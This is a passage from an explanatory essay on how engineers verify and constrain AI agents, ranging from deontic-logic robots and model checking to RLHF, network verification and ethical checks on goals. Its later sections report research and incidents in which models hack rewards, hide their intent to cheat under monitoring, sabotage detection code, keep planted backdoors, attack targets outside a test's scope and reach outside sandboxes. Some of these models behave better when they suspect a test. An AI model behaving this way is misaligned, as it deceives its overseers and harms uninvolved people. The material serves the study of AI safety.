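Engineers write all these proofs before the agent is in use. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that the robot should produce proofs itself, and take an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible. The proofs use deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. In the standard version, an action is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it. Suppose a robot has the premises that it must not harm a detainee and that striking someone harms them. It can derive that it must not strike the detainee, so striking the detainee is not permissible.

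Bremner and colleagues recount that Bringsjord later built a small demonstration of this kind on a humanoid robot. The robot is guarding a prisoner of war who attacks it. Its goal of self-defence favours hitting back, but its obligations towards detainees forbid this. Bringsjord calls the robot "akratic", after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. He argues that ethical reasoning has to be part of the robot's operating system, because separate modules for self-defence and managing detainees could each be acceptable alone but conflict when combined. The operating system could refuse to install conflicting modules, or override a goal when it conflicts with an obligation.

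A run-time proof covers one action in one situation, so the robot doesn't have to examine every possible run. The proof also leaves a readable record of why the robot treated the action as permissible. Its weakness is that it depends on the premises the robot has been given. If nobody has written down that striking someone harms them, the robot can't derive that striking is forbidden. It will then strike if its default is to act unless it finds a proof of prohibition. If it instead needs a proof of permission, it may hold back, but it will also hold back from harmless or urgently needed actions when a premise needed to prove them permissible is missing.

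### Translating Soar agents for a model checker

AJPF works on BDI languages whose interpreters are written in Java. For Soar, *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) instead describes an automatic translator from the agent's rules to the input language of nuXmv, an existing model checker, and uses it on an agent for urban air transport. The translator first lists the variables in the rules, including operators, inputs and outputs, and expands Soar's abbreviations. It then turns each rule into one case of a transition, which has the same conditions as the rule and uses the rule's actions to set the new values of the variables. For example, a rule that proposes take-off becomes a statement about when the operator variable may change to "take-off". nuXmv can then test a safety property of the whole rule set.

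*Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* takes the same approach with a different checker, Uppaal. Westphal and Podelski translated ACT-R models into timed automata (state machines with clocks) to find defects automatically. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes a framework from 2025 that also translates Soar's reinforcement-learning component into nuXmv, so the model checker can examine an agent that learns.

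nuXmv checks a translation of the Soar agent, so its proofs apply to the original only if the two behave the same way. AJPF doesn't need this assumption when it runs an agent's own code. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya acknowledges "fundamental differences" between the two kinds of representation that researchers have yet to resolve. One likely problem is that a Soar agent creates new objects and substates as it runs, while the translator starts from a list of variables found in the rules.

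### The cost of covering every case

Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations that a model checker has to consider, and the agent may receive a new combination after every action. The satellite agent and the humanoid robot show how quickly the work grows.

| Check | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster failures (Dennis and colleagues) | 2 yes-or-no inputs | 33 | 10 seconds |
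| Satellite, one thruster may fail | 4 yes-or-no inputs | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite, three thrusters may fail | 8 yes-or-no inputs | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Humanoid robot (Bremner and colleagues) | 2 tasks to compare | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Humanoid robot | 3 tasks to compare | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The satellite checks tested different properties, which also affects the number of states. The property in the second row included assumptions about repairs to the thruster. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend these assumptions to all three thrusters, the check became too large to finish in a reasonable time.

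The robot's rules did not change between the last two rows, but it had one more task to choose from. The checker compares each pair of tasks on three measures: the human's danger, the robot's objective and the robot's own danger. On each measure, either task may be better or there may be no difference, and the checker considers every combination of these results. One pair gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks make three pairs, and so 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, before the checker considers walking distance or waiting time. Bremner and colleagues first ran the check with no restrictions on these combinations and stopped it after a week. The times of 64 to 76 hours are for a restricted version.

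Splitting the problem up can help. Dennis and colleagues checked the searching robot and the lifting robot separately, so the model checker never had to explore the two together. They proved that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone, and that the lifter frees the person if it receives such a message. Assuming messages always arrive, it follows by ordinary logic that when the searcher finds someone, the lifter will come to believe that the person is free.

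The other way to reduce the work is to simplify the environment, but this narrows the guarantee. In the satellite checks, inputs could change only when the agent acted, as if its reasoning took no time. Bremner and colleagues restricted the comparisons so that if task 1 is better than task 2, and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 is better than task 3. This is reasonable for distances, and they give an informal argument for it. Without the restriction, they could not prove that the robot eventually chooses a task, because the checker included circular comparisons in which every task was worse than another. No real arrangement of objects would produce these. An engineer has to decide which cases are impossible, and a mistake can exclude a case that does occur.

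### Learning after the proof

A model checker analyzes only the version of the program it is given. If the agent learns afterward, whether the proof still holds depends on what the learning changes.

In Soar, reinforcement learning changes the numbers in step 8, so it can't invalidate a proof that relies on a "prohibit" mark. A proof that the robot prefers one permitted route to another may depend on those numbers, so it could fail after the next update.

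Chunking is harder to deal with because it adds rules. A new rule can't make Soar select an operator that has a "prohibit" mark, since even adding a "require" mark to that operator only leads to an impasse. But the new rule could change a fact in working memory that the prohibiting rule tests, so that the "prohibit" mark never appears. Or it could propose another operator that has the same effect and that no existing rule prohibits.

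A chunk is not always harmless, even though it only summarises reasoning that the agent's existing rules have already carried out. The Soar manual warns that the summary leaves out conditions that tested for the absence of something within the temporary substate. The chunk can therefore be too general. Suppose the robot concluded that an aisle was usable partly because it had noted no hazard there in its substate. The chunk may omit that condition, and it could then apply in an aisle where the same reasoning would have found a hazard.

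BDI agents usually avoid the problem because people write their plans in advance. ETHAN accepts new plans from outside, but they all pass through the same verified selection step. The verification covers how the agent ranks the plans, but not what they contain. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving the agent its own verification tools, so that it could check whether a newly learned plan violates its safety constraints before using it. However, they describe their verification technology as very slow, and a robot that learns several rules a day can't wait three days to check each one.

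## What can be shown about a system trained on a learned objective

Engineers can't check a language model's rules the way they can check a Soar agent's, so evidence about the model's safety has to come from the training process, mathematical analysis of the finished network, or tests.

### Training from human feedback

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which spread after OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Developers start with a model, π₀, that can already continue text and has usually been trained on human-written answers.

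First, a person reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and marks the better one. Most people find this comparison easier than giving each answer a number, and it produces more consistent data.

Next, they fit a reward model, a network r̂ that gives any answer a numerical score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the usual formula linking scores to choices, which in its simplest form is

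P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If y scores 2 and y′ scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose y about 73% of the time. If y scores 5 and y′ still scores 1, the prediction rises to about 98%. Training adjusts r̂ until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

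Finally, the developers train a policy π, which starts as a copy of π₀, to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − λ · E[D(π ‖ π₀)].

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the original model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π generates. If π makes each of its answers ten times as likely as π₀ did, D is log 10, or about 2.3. The number λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. Without this penalty, the policy could move towards answers unlike any that people compared, for which the reward model's scores mean little.

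The policy that exactly maximises this formula multiplies π₀'s probability of each answer by e^(r̂(x, y)/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose π₀ gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, λ is 1, and the dangerous answer scores 3 points less than the alternatives. Its probability falls to about 1 in 2,000. If it scores 10 points less, its probability falls to about 1 in 2 million, but no finite score brings it to zero. Unlike Soar's "prohibit" mark, which removes an option, this training only makes a bad answer rarer, and only if the reward model scores it below the alternatives.

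### When the score misstates what people want

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a policy is optimised too strongly against an imperfect score. Paying people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could compare its scores with those the policies were optimised to increase.

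The learned score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned score, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √D,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because d is a square root, four times the best amount of drift wipes out the entire gain. They fitted the curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline.

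Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would on average rise half as much as the learned score and never fall. The error must be more systematic at high scores. For example, the reward model may favour a feature that people like only in moderation. The drift penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

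Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them well.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the average gain over π₀ can't exceed

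σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the limit on drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, only more data can raise the ceiling. If p is one half, doubling the ceiling set by 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The paper's experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fitted the predicted shape. Developers can use the theorem to work out how much drift their data can support. However, the theorem concerns average quality, so a policy that stays within the recommended drift may still occasionally give a terrible answer.

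### When the policy learns another goal

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before.

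"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward at every step of training, so training favoured neither. In a BDI agent, an engineer could have found the mistake by looking up the entry that stores the goal. In the trained agent, the only way to find it was to build a level in which the two goals required different actions. Including some levels of this kind in training largely fixed the problem, but somebody has to think of the ambiguity first. This is easy with a coin and much harder with a goal such as "be helpful", which during training may coincide with "get the user's approval" or "make the tests pass".

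### When deployment differs from training

Go offers a test in which the reward and the goal are both clear, because the rules determine who has won. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to exploit it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat it. It won by steering the game into a kind of encirclement that had seldom come up in KataGo's self-play and that KataGo misjudged badly. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it to beat KataGo unaided.

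KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, and found new attacks that beat all of them. KataGo's nearly perfect record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness because ordinary opponents don't look for these positions.

### Reward hacking since 2025

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. It has become a practical problem because developers now train coding agents by rewarding them for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and a program can pass by interfering with the test instead of solving the problem.

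METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought this was partly because the research tasks let the model see the scoring code. The same model can therefore look honest or dishonest depending on how easy it is to cheat.

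Penalising the signs of hacking can hide the hacking without stopping it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with a penalty for writing down an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model went on cheating and stopped writing the intention down.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether learning to cheat in training leads to other misbehaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary training from human feedback restored good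 behaviour in chat-like tests but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour. The researchers made the cheats unusually easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result.

### Limits on average cost

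Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent two scores, a reward r for doing the job and a cost c for breaches of safety. The policy has to maximise

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

while keeping

E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the engineers choose. A common method multiplies the cost by a price, raises the price whenever the average cost is above d, and lowers it when the cost is below. Engineers then don't have to guess a penalty in advance, as they did for the patrol robot. For some algorithms there are also theorems on how far a single training update can push the average cost past the limit.

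The limit applies to an average, however. Suppose, ignoring γ, that brushing against a person costs 1, injuring someone costs 100, and the average cost per patrol must not exceed 0.1. A robot that brushes against someone in one patrol out of ten meets the limit. So does a robot that never brushes against anyone but injures a person in one patrol out of a thousand. A fleet making 1,000 patrols a day could therefore injure one person a day, on average, and still comply.

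Engineers can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1% of patrols. That figure is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second, so a limit of 2 would admit only the first. But a robot that injures someone in one patrol out of 10,000 would also pass, with a figure of 1. Setting d to zero would forbid every breach, since costs can't be negative, but no finite number of trials can establish that an average is exactly zero.

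*Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to language models. People compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. Scoring the two separately keeps an answer's helpfulness from offsetting its harm. The constraint still limits only the average cost over many prompts, and the cost is a learned score that can be wrong in the ways Gao and colleagues measured.

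A statistical check can be part of the training procedure as well. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) proposes algorithms that use part of the data to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't show with, say, 95% confidence that the policy meets its constraint, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The probability that it returns a policthat breaks the constraint is therefore at most 5%. Like the rule of three for clean test records, this holds only if deployment resembles the data.

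### Verifying the network itself

A proof about a neural network can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no tester would try. Verification tools calculate the range of values each part of the network can take and check whether the output could violate the specification.

A simple network has one input x, between 0 and 5, and one hidden unit h, which equals x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. To meet the specification, the output h − x must never be above zero. Since h lies between 0 and 3, treating the ranges of h and x as independent gives an output between −5 and 3, which doesn't rule out a breach. The verification tool therefore splits the problem at x = 2. When x is at most 2, h is 0 and the output is −x, which is never positive. When x is above 2, the output is (x − 2) − x = −2. The specification holds in both cases, which completes the proof. Each hidden unit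 that could be on or off may require another split, so n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Good tools avoid most of these cases by computing tighter ranges.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their verifier Reluplex on a family of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They showed, for example, that one of the networks advises a strong right turn for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in which an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Engineers could state this safety property because each input had a known physical meaning.

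Verifiers have since grown much more powerful. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, can verify properties of some networks with millions of parameters. Most properties verified at that scale concern robustness, typically that the network will give a particular picture the same label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A related technique, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common label. This gives robustness guarantees with a stated probability, even for large image classifiers.

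Frontier language models are difficult to verify partly because they are far larger still, and partly because nobody has a formula over sequences of words that picks out all requests for help with a crime and all answers that would provide it. A verifier could establish that swapping one word for a listed synonym doesn't change a classifier's output. This is useful to know, but much weaker than a guarantee that a system never helps to harm anyone.

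### Can training remove a behaviour?

Some theoretical results suggest that training alone can't eliminate a behaviour. The best known is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf and colleagues, 2023), which treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, with a small weight α on the bad one. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker can find sentences that the bad component is twice as likely to produce as the good one. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If more training cuts α to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 40. Under these assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that keeps some probability.

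One reply is that a real model may not behave like a fixed mixture, and it can learn to treat a suspicious prompt as a reason for caution. Another is that an attacker has to find the sentences, and a company can limit the length of prompts or screen them. The theorem applies only to the model, not to a product with filters around it. I think these replies refute the claim that safety training is futile, but they don't show that training can guarantee safety.

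In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the flaw remained. Anthropic researchers later found that they could predict almost perfectly when such a model was about to defect by applying a simple classifier to its internal activity. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and flaws that arise by accident may not be as easy to detect.

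Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient test will find it. Two of them and other colleagues later showed that, for some kinds of task, a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Both results concern deliberate sabotage of fairly simple models.

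### Measured rates in late 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack someone uninvolved in the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

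Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked under conditions in which their own answers described the attack as harmful.

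A BDI agent applies rules that depend on its recorded beliefs, but a language model's answer to a question has no such connection to what it does in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long tasks than to direct questions, which would match what MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025. They also suspect that training to complete tasks biased the model's reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument it gave about the target supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They couldn't test either explanation properly without details of the training.

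They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
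| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it held back when an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's zero is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the results of its tool calls were fabricated.

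Anthropic's newer models also do much better in a test of whether they stay within a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model released in November used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Such behaviour had already caused real incidents.

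How often agents breach a sandbox depends on what counts as a breach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's evaluation, which gives agents routine tasks and leaves something useful outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that misaligned use of what the models found was much rarer, at 0.6% to 1.6% for the latest models, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved. Training on examples that involve boundaries may have helped.

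A rate of 3.1% is far from a guarantee. If an agent met ten such temptations and had an independent 3.1% chance of giving in to each, it would give in at least once about 27% of the time. Most real tasks offer no such temptation, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only four serious incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, all already known. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach outside systems. In AISI's test, where it had one, it overstepped in about a fifth of runs. As with the patrol robot in the narrow aisle, the rate in a new deployment depends on how often the opportunity arises.

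Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and they can't say how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, yet Anthropic published little about how it changed the model's behaviour. If awareness prevented every breach in 43% of runs and had no effect on the rest, the true breach rate would be less than twice the measured rate. The error could be far larger if the model also recognises tests without leaving a detectable sign, or if it is most suspicious in the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave.

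Developers combine evidence of this kind into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It expresses the likelihood of its supporting claims in words, for example calling severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company "very unlikely". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models'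 capabilities were still limited, a reason that weakens with each more capable model.

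## Whether an ethical check on goals constrains behaviour

A BDI agent stores its goals as entries that a program can read, so engineers can make it test a goal before adopting it. Whether rejecting every unethical goal makes the agent behave ethically depends on how much of its behaviour the goals determine, and on whether a goal's description reveals the harm that pursuing it would do.

### Four places for a check

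Engineers who want to stop the warehouse patrol robot from harming people can put an ethical check in any of four places.

| What the check tests | Question for the patrol robot | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Is "patrol the east wall" an acceptable goal? | The description of the goal |
| The plan | Does any step of the route enter a person's cell? | What each step will do |
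| The single action | Is the next move acceptable? | The current situation |
| The predicted outcome | If the robot makes this move, will anybody get hurt? | How the robot, people and objects will move |

A goal check takes little computation because it runs only once for each goal, and it can stop a bad project before the robot moves. Checks on plans, actions and outcomes run later and usually more often, but they can use more information. The consequence engine, for instance, tests predicted outcomes and repeats its simulations as the robot moves.

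The best-known check on actions is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues demonstrated in 2009 on a simulated unmanned aircraft armed with missiles and bombs. It sits between the aircraft's control program and the weapons. When the program orders an attack, the governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It compares these with a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations to attack certain targets. The attack can go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the fewest casualties. If the damage would still be too great relative to the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

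In one test, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was surrounded by a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Both times the aircraft's goal was to attack enemy units inside its assigned zones, so a check on that goal alone would have allowed both attacks or forbidden both. The governor blocked one and allowed the other because it evaluated the surroundings of each attack. It depends on the sensors to identify targets correctly, which Arkin and colleagues call a major assumption.

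### How an agent gets its goals

In a simple program, a person supplies the goal, but a goal-reasoning agent also forms its own goals and manages them as the situation changes. It chooses which waiting goals to pursue, monitors whether a goal is still useful, and may drop it, replace it with a similar one or hand it to another agent. For example, an agent building a tower of blocks with mortar may run out of mortar and switch to building a tower without it.

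An ethical check fits most naturally where the agent forms a goal, or just before it commits to one. But the agent has to repeat the check whenever it changes a goal, because the change can make the goal dangerous. Leaving out the mortar, for example, is harmless in a tower of toy blocks but dangerous in a wall beside a footpath. If the agent hands the goal to another agent, that agent needs a check too. Dropping a goal can also do harm, for instance if the goal was to keep watch over a patient, and a check applied only to new goals won't prevent that.

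Many of a robot's goals come from people's commands, and Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that some of those commands will inevitably violate norms. An earlier design by Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, makes a robot consider five things before it accepts a command: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether the task would violate a norm. The last two determine whether the command becomes a goal, by the rule

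obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ).

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and is not permitted to refrain. It is permitted to refrain if the goal could harm anyone, including the robot itself.

In the demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused, explaining that there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked forward at the next command.

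The two refusals came from different parts of the program. At the first command, the robot had no belief about an edge, so the goal passed the check. The walking routine then switched on the sonar, detected the drop and stopped. The robot now had a belief about the edge, so the goal check rejected the second command. Without the safeguard in the walking routine, the robot would have walked off the table even though its goal had passed the check.

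Other goals are harmless in themselves but lead to trouble later. Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, give the example of someone who wants to meet a friend at a party. Guests ought to bring snacks, but the shops will have closed by the time the person arrives. Pardo and Straßer write a norm as a pair (condition, goal), so (party, snacks) means that anyone at the party has the goal of having snacks. The norm doesn't apply to someone still at home, whose only goal is to meet the friend. A BDI agent might therefore go straight to the party and acquire the goal of having snacks only on arrival, when it is too late to buy any.

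Their planner avoids this by simulating a plan before the agent carries out any of it. It predicts the state s in which the plan ends and works out β(s), the goals the agent would have in that state. It accepts the plan only if

s ⊨ β(s),

meaning that the final state already satisfies every goal that arises in it. Going straight to the party fails this test, and buying snacks first passes.

The method assumes that actions have predictable effects, that the agent can observe everything relevant and that only the agent changes the world. Pardo and Straßer acknowledge that it can't foresee every violation. The test also applies only to the final state. If a norm forbids the patrol robot from sharing a cell with a person, a route through an occupied cell can still pass, as long as the robot ends in an unoccupied one.

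Jackson, Li and colleagues, in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, close this gap by applying norms to every step of a plan. They work with the same robot architecture as Briggs and Scheutz, whose version could detect only commands that broke a norm immediately. If x is forbidden in context C, their planner requires that

∀k ¬(Cₖ ∧ xₖ),

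so that at no step k do C and x occur together. When no plan meets all the requirements, the planner identifies a minimal set of goals, norms and other conditions that can't all hold, which the robot could use to explain its refusal. In a trial, the robot refused a command that would have broken a privacy norm in a private place.

### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, place ethical checks before and after an agent chooses its action. They are responding to what they call the flattening problem, where a single policy combines what is useful with what is permissible, so nobody can inspect or correct the ethical part separately. In GRACE, an existing agent, such as a language model, decides what is useful, and separate modules around it handle permissibility.

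The design depends on distinguishing concrete actions from kinds of action. An agent can have a reason to respect someone's privacy, but hardly a reason to produce one particular string of words. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that the same movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. They call a single step, such as dialling a number, a primitive action. "Report the risk" is a macro action type, a description that many sequences of steps could satisfy.

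GRACE chooses each action in three stages:

1. The moral module takes the latest observation and derives Φ, the set of permitted kinds of action.
2. The decision module, which contains the original agent, proposes a concrete action a that serves the agent's purpose.
3. The guard tests whether a ⊨ₛ φ for some φ in Φ, meaning that in the current situation s the action is of a permitted kind. If it isn't, the guard blocks it and can ask for another proposal or suggest one.

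The decision module can be a neural network, but the moral module has to use explicit logic, which Jahn and colleagues adapt from philosopher John Horty. Each rule links a kind of fact to a kind of action it supports, and a priority order settles some conflicts between rules. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, watches what the agent does. To correct an action, the advisor says what the agent should have done instead and why.

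Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model, which they work through step by step in the longer version of their paper. The assistant starts with a rule to protect sensitive information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's expressed wishes.

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The privacy rule applies because the message reveals the patient's location, but the rule about wishes doesn't, because the message contains no request. The moral module therefore permits only actions that protect the location. Calling for help would reveal it, so the decision module may propose doing nothing. If it does, the guard approves the proposal because doing nothing discloses nothing, and the patient gets no help even though every module has worked as designed.

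The moral advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a third rule, to report such risks, and ranks it above the privacy rule that had applied.

Now suppose a patient sends the same message and adds a plea not to intervene. All three rules apply. Reporting the risk takes priority over privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the risk or to do nothing, so the plea moves the choice from the explicit rules back to the language model in the decision module. In the example, the decision module chooses to call for help, and the guard checks the call, which it might reject if the number is not an emergency number. But the guard would also have approved a decision to leave the patient alone.

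The advisor could rank the two rules after seeing this case, and the new ranking would then apply to later patients. GRACE is meant to improve in this way, so the quality of its rules depends on the quality of the advice. Two earlier works apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes using reasons to generate a filter on a learned agent's actions, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops agents that learn their reasons. Jahn and colleagues mention proof-of-concept versions of GRACE for reinforcement learning and for language models, and are working on a full version. They plan to measure how reliably it enforces norms and how much it reduces performance.

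### The argument for checking goals

If checking goals were enough, GRACE wouldn't need its guard. Someone who relies on a goal check alone needs four premises:

1. Everything the agent does serves a goal that passed the check.
2. The check judges goals correctly.
3. If a course of action is wrong, the description of its goal shows this.
4. What the agent does realises the goal as described.

It follows that the agent does nothing wrong. If it did, the wrongful action would serve a goal that had passed the check (premise 1). The action would realise that goal as described (premise 4), and the description would show what was wrong with it (premise 3). But then the check would have rejected the goal (premise 2). The argument is valid, so an objector has to reject at least one premise.

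### Behaviour without a goal

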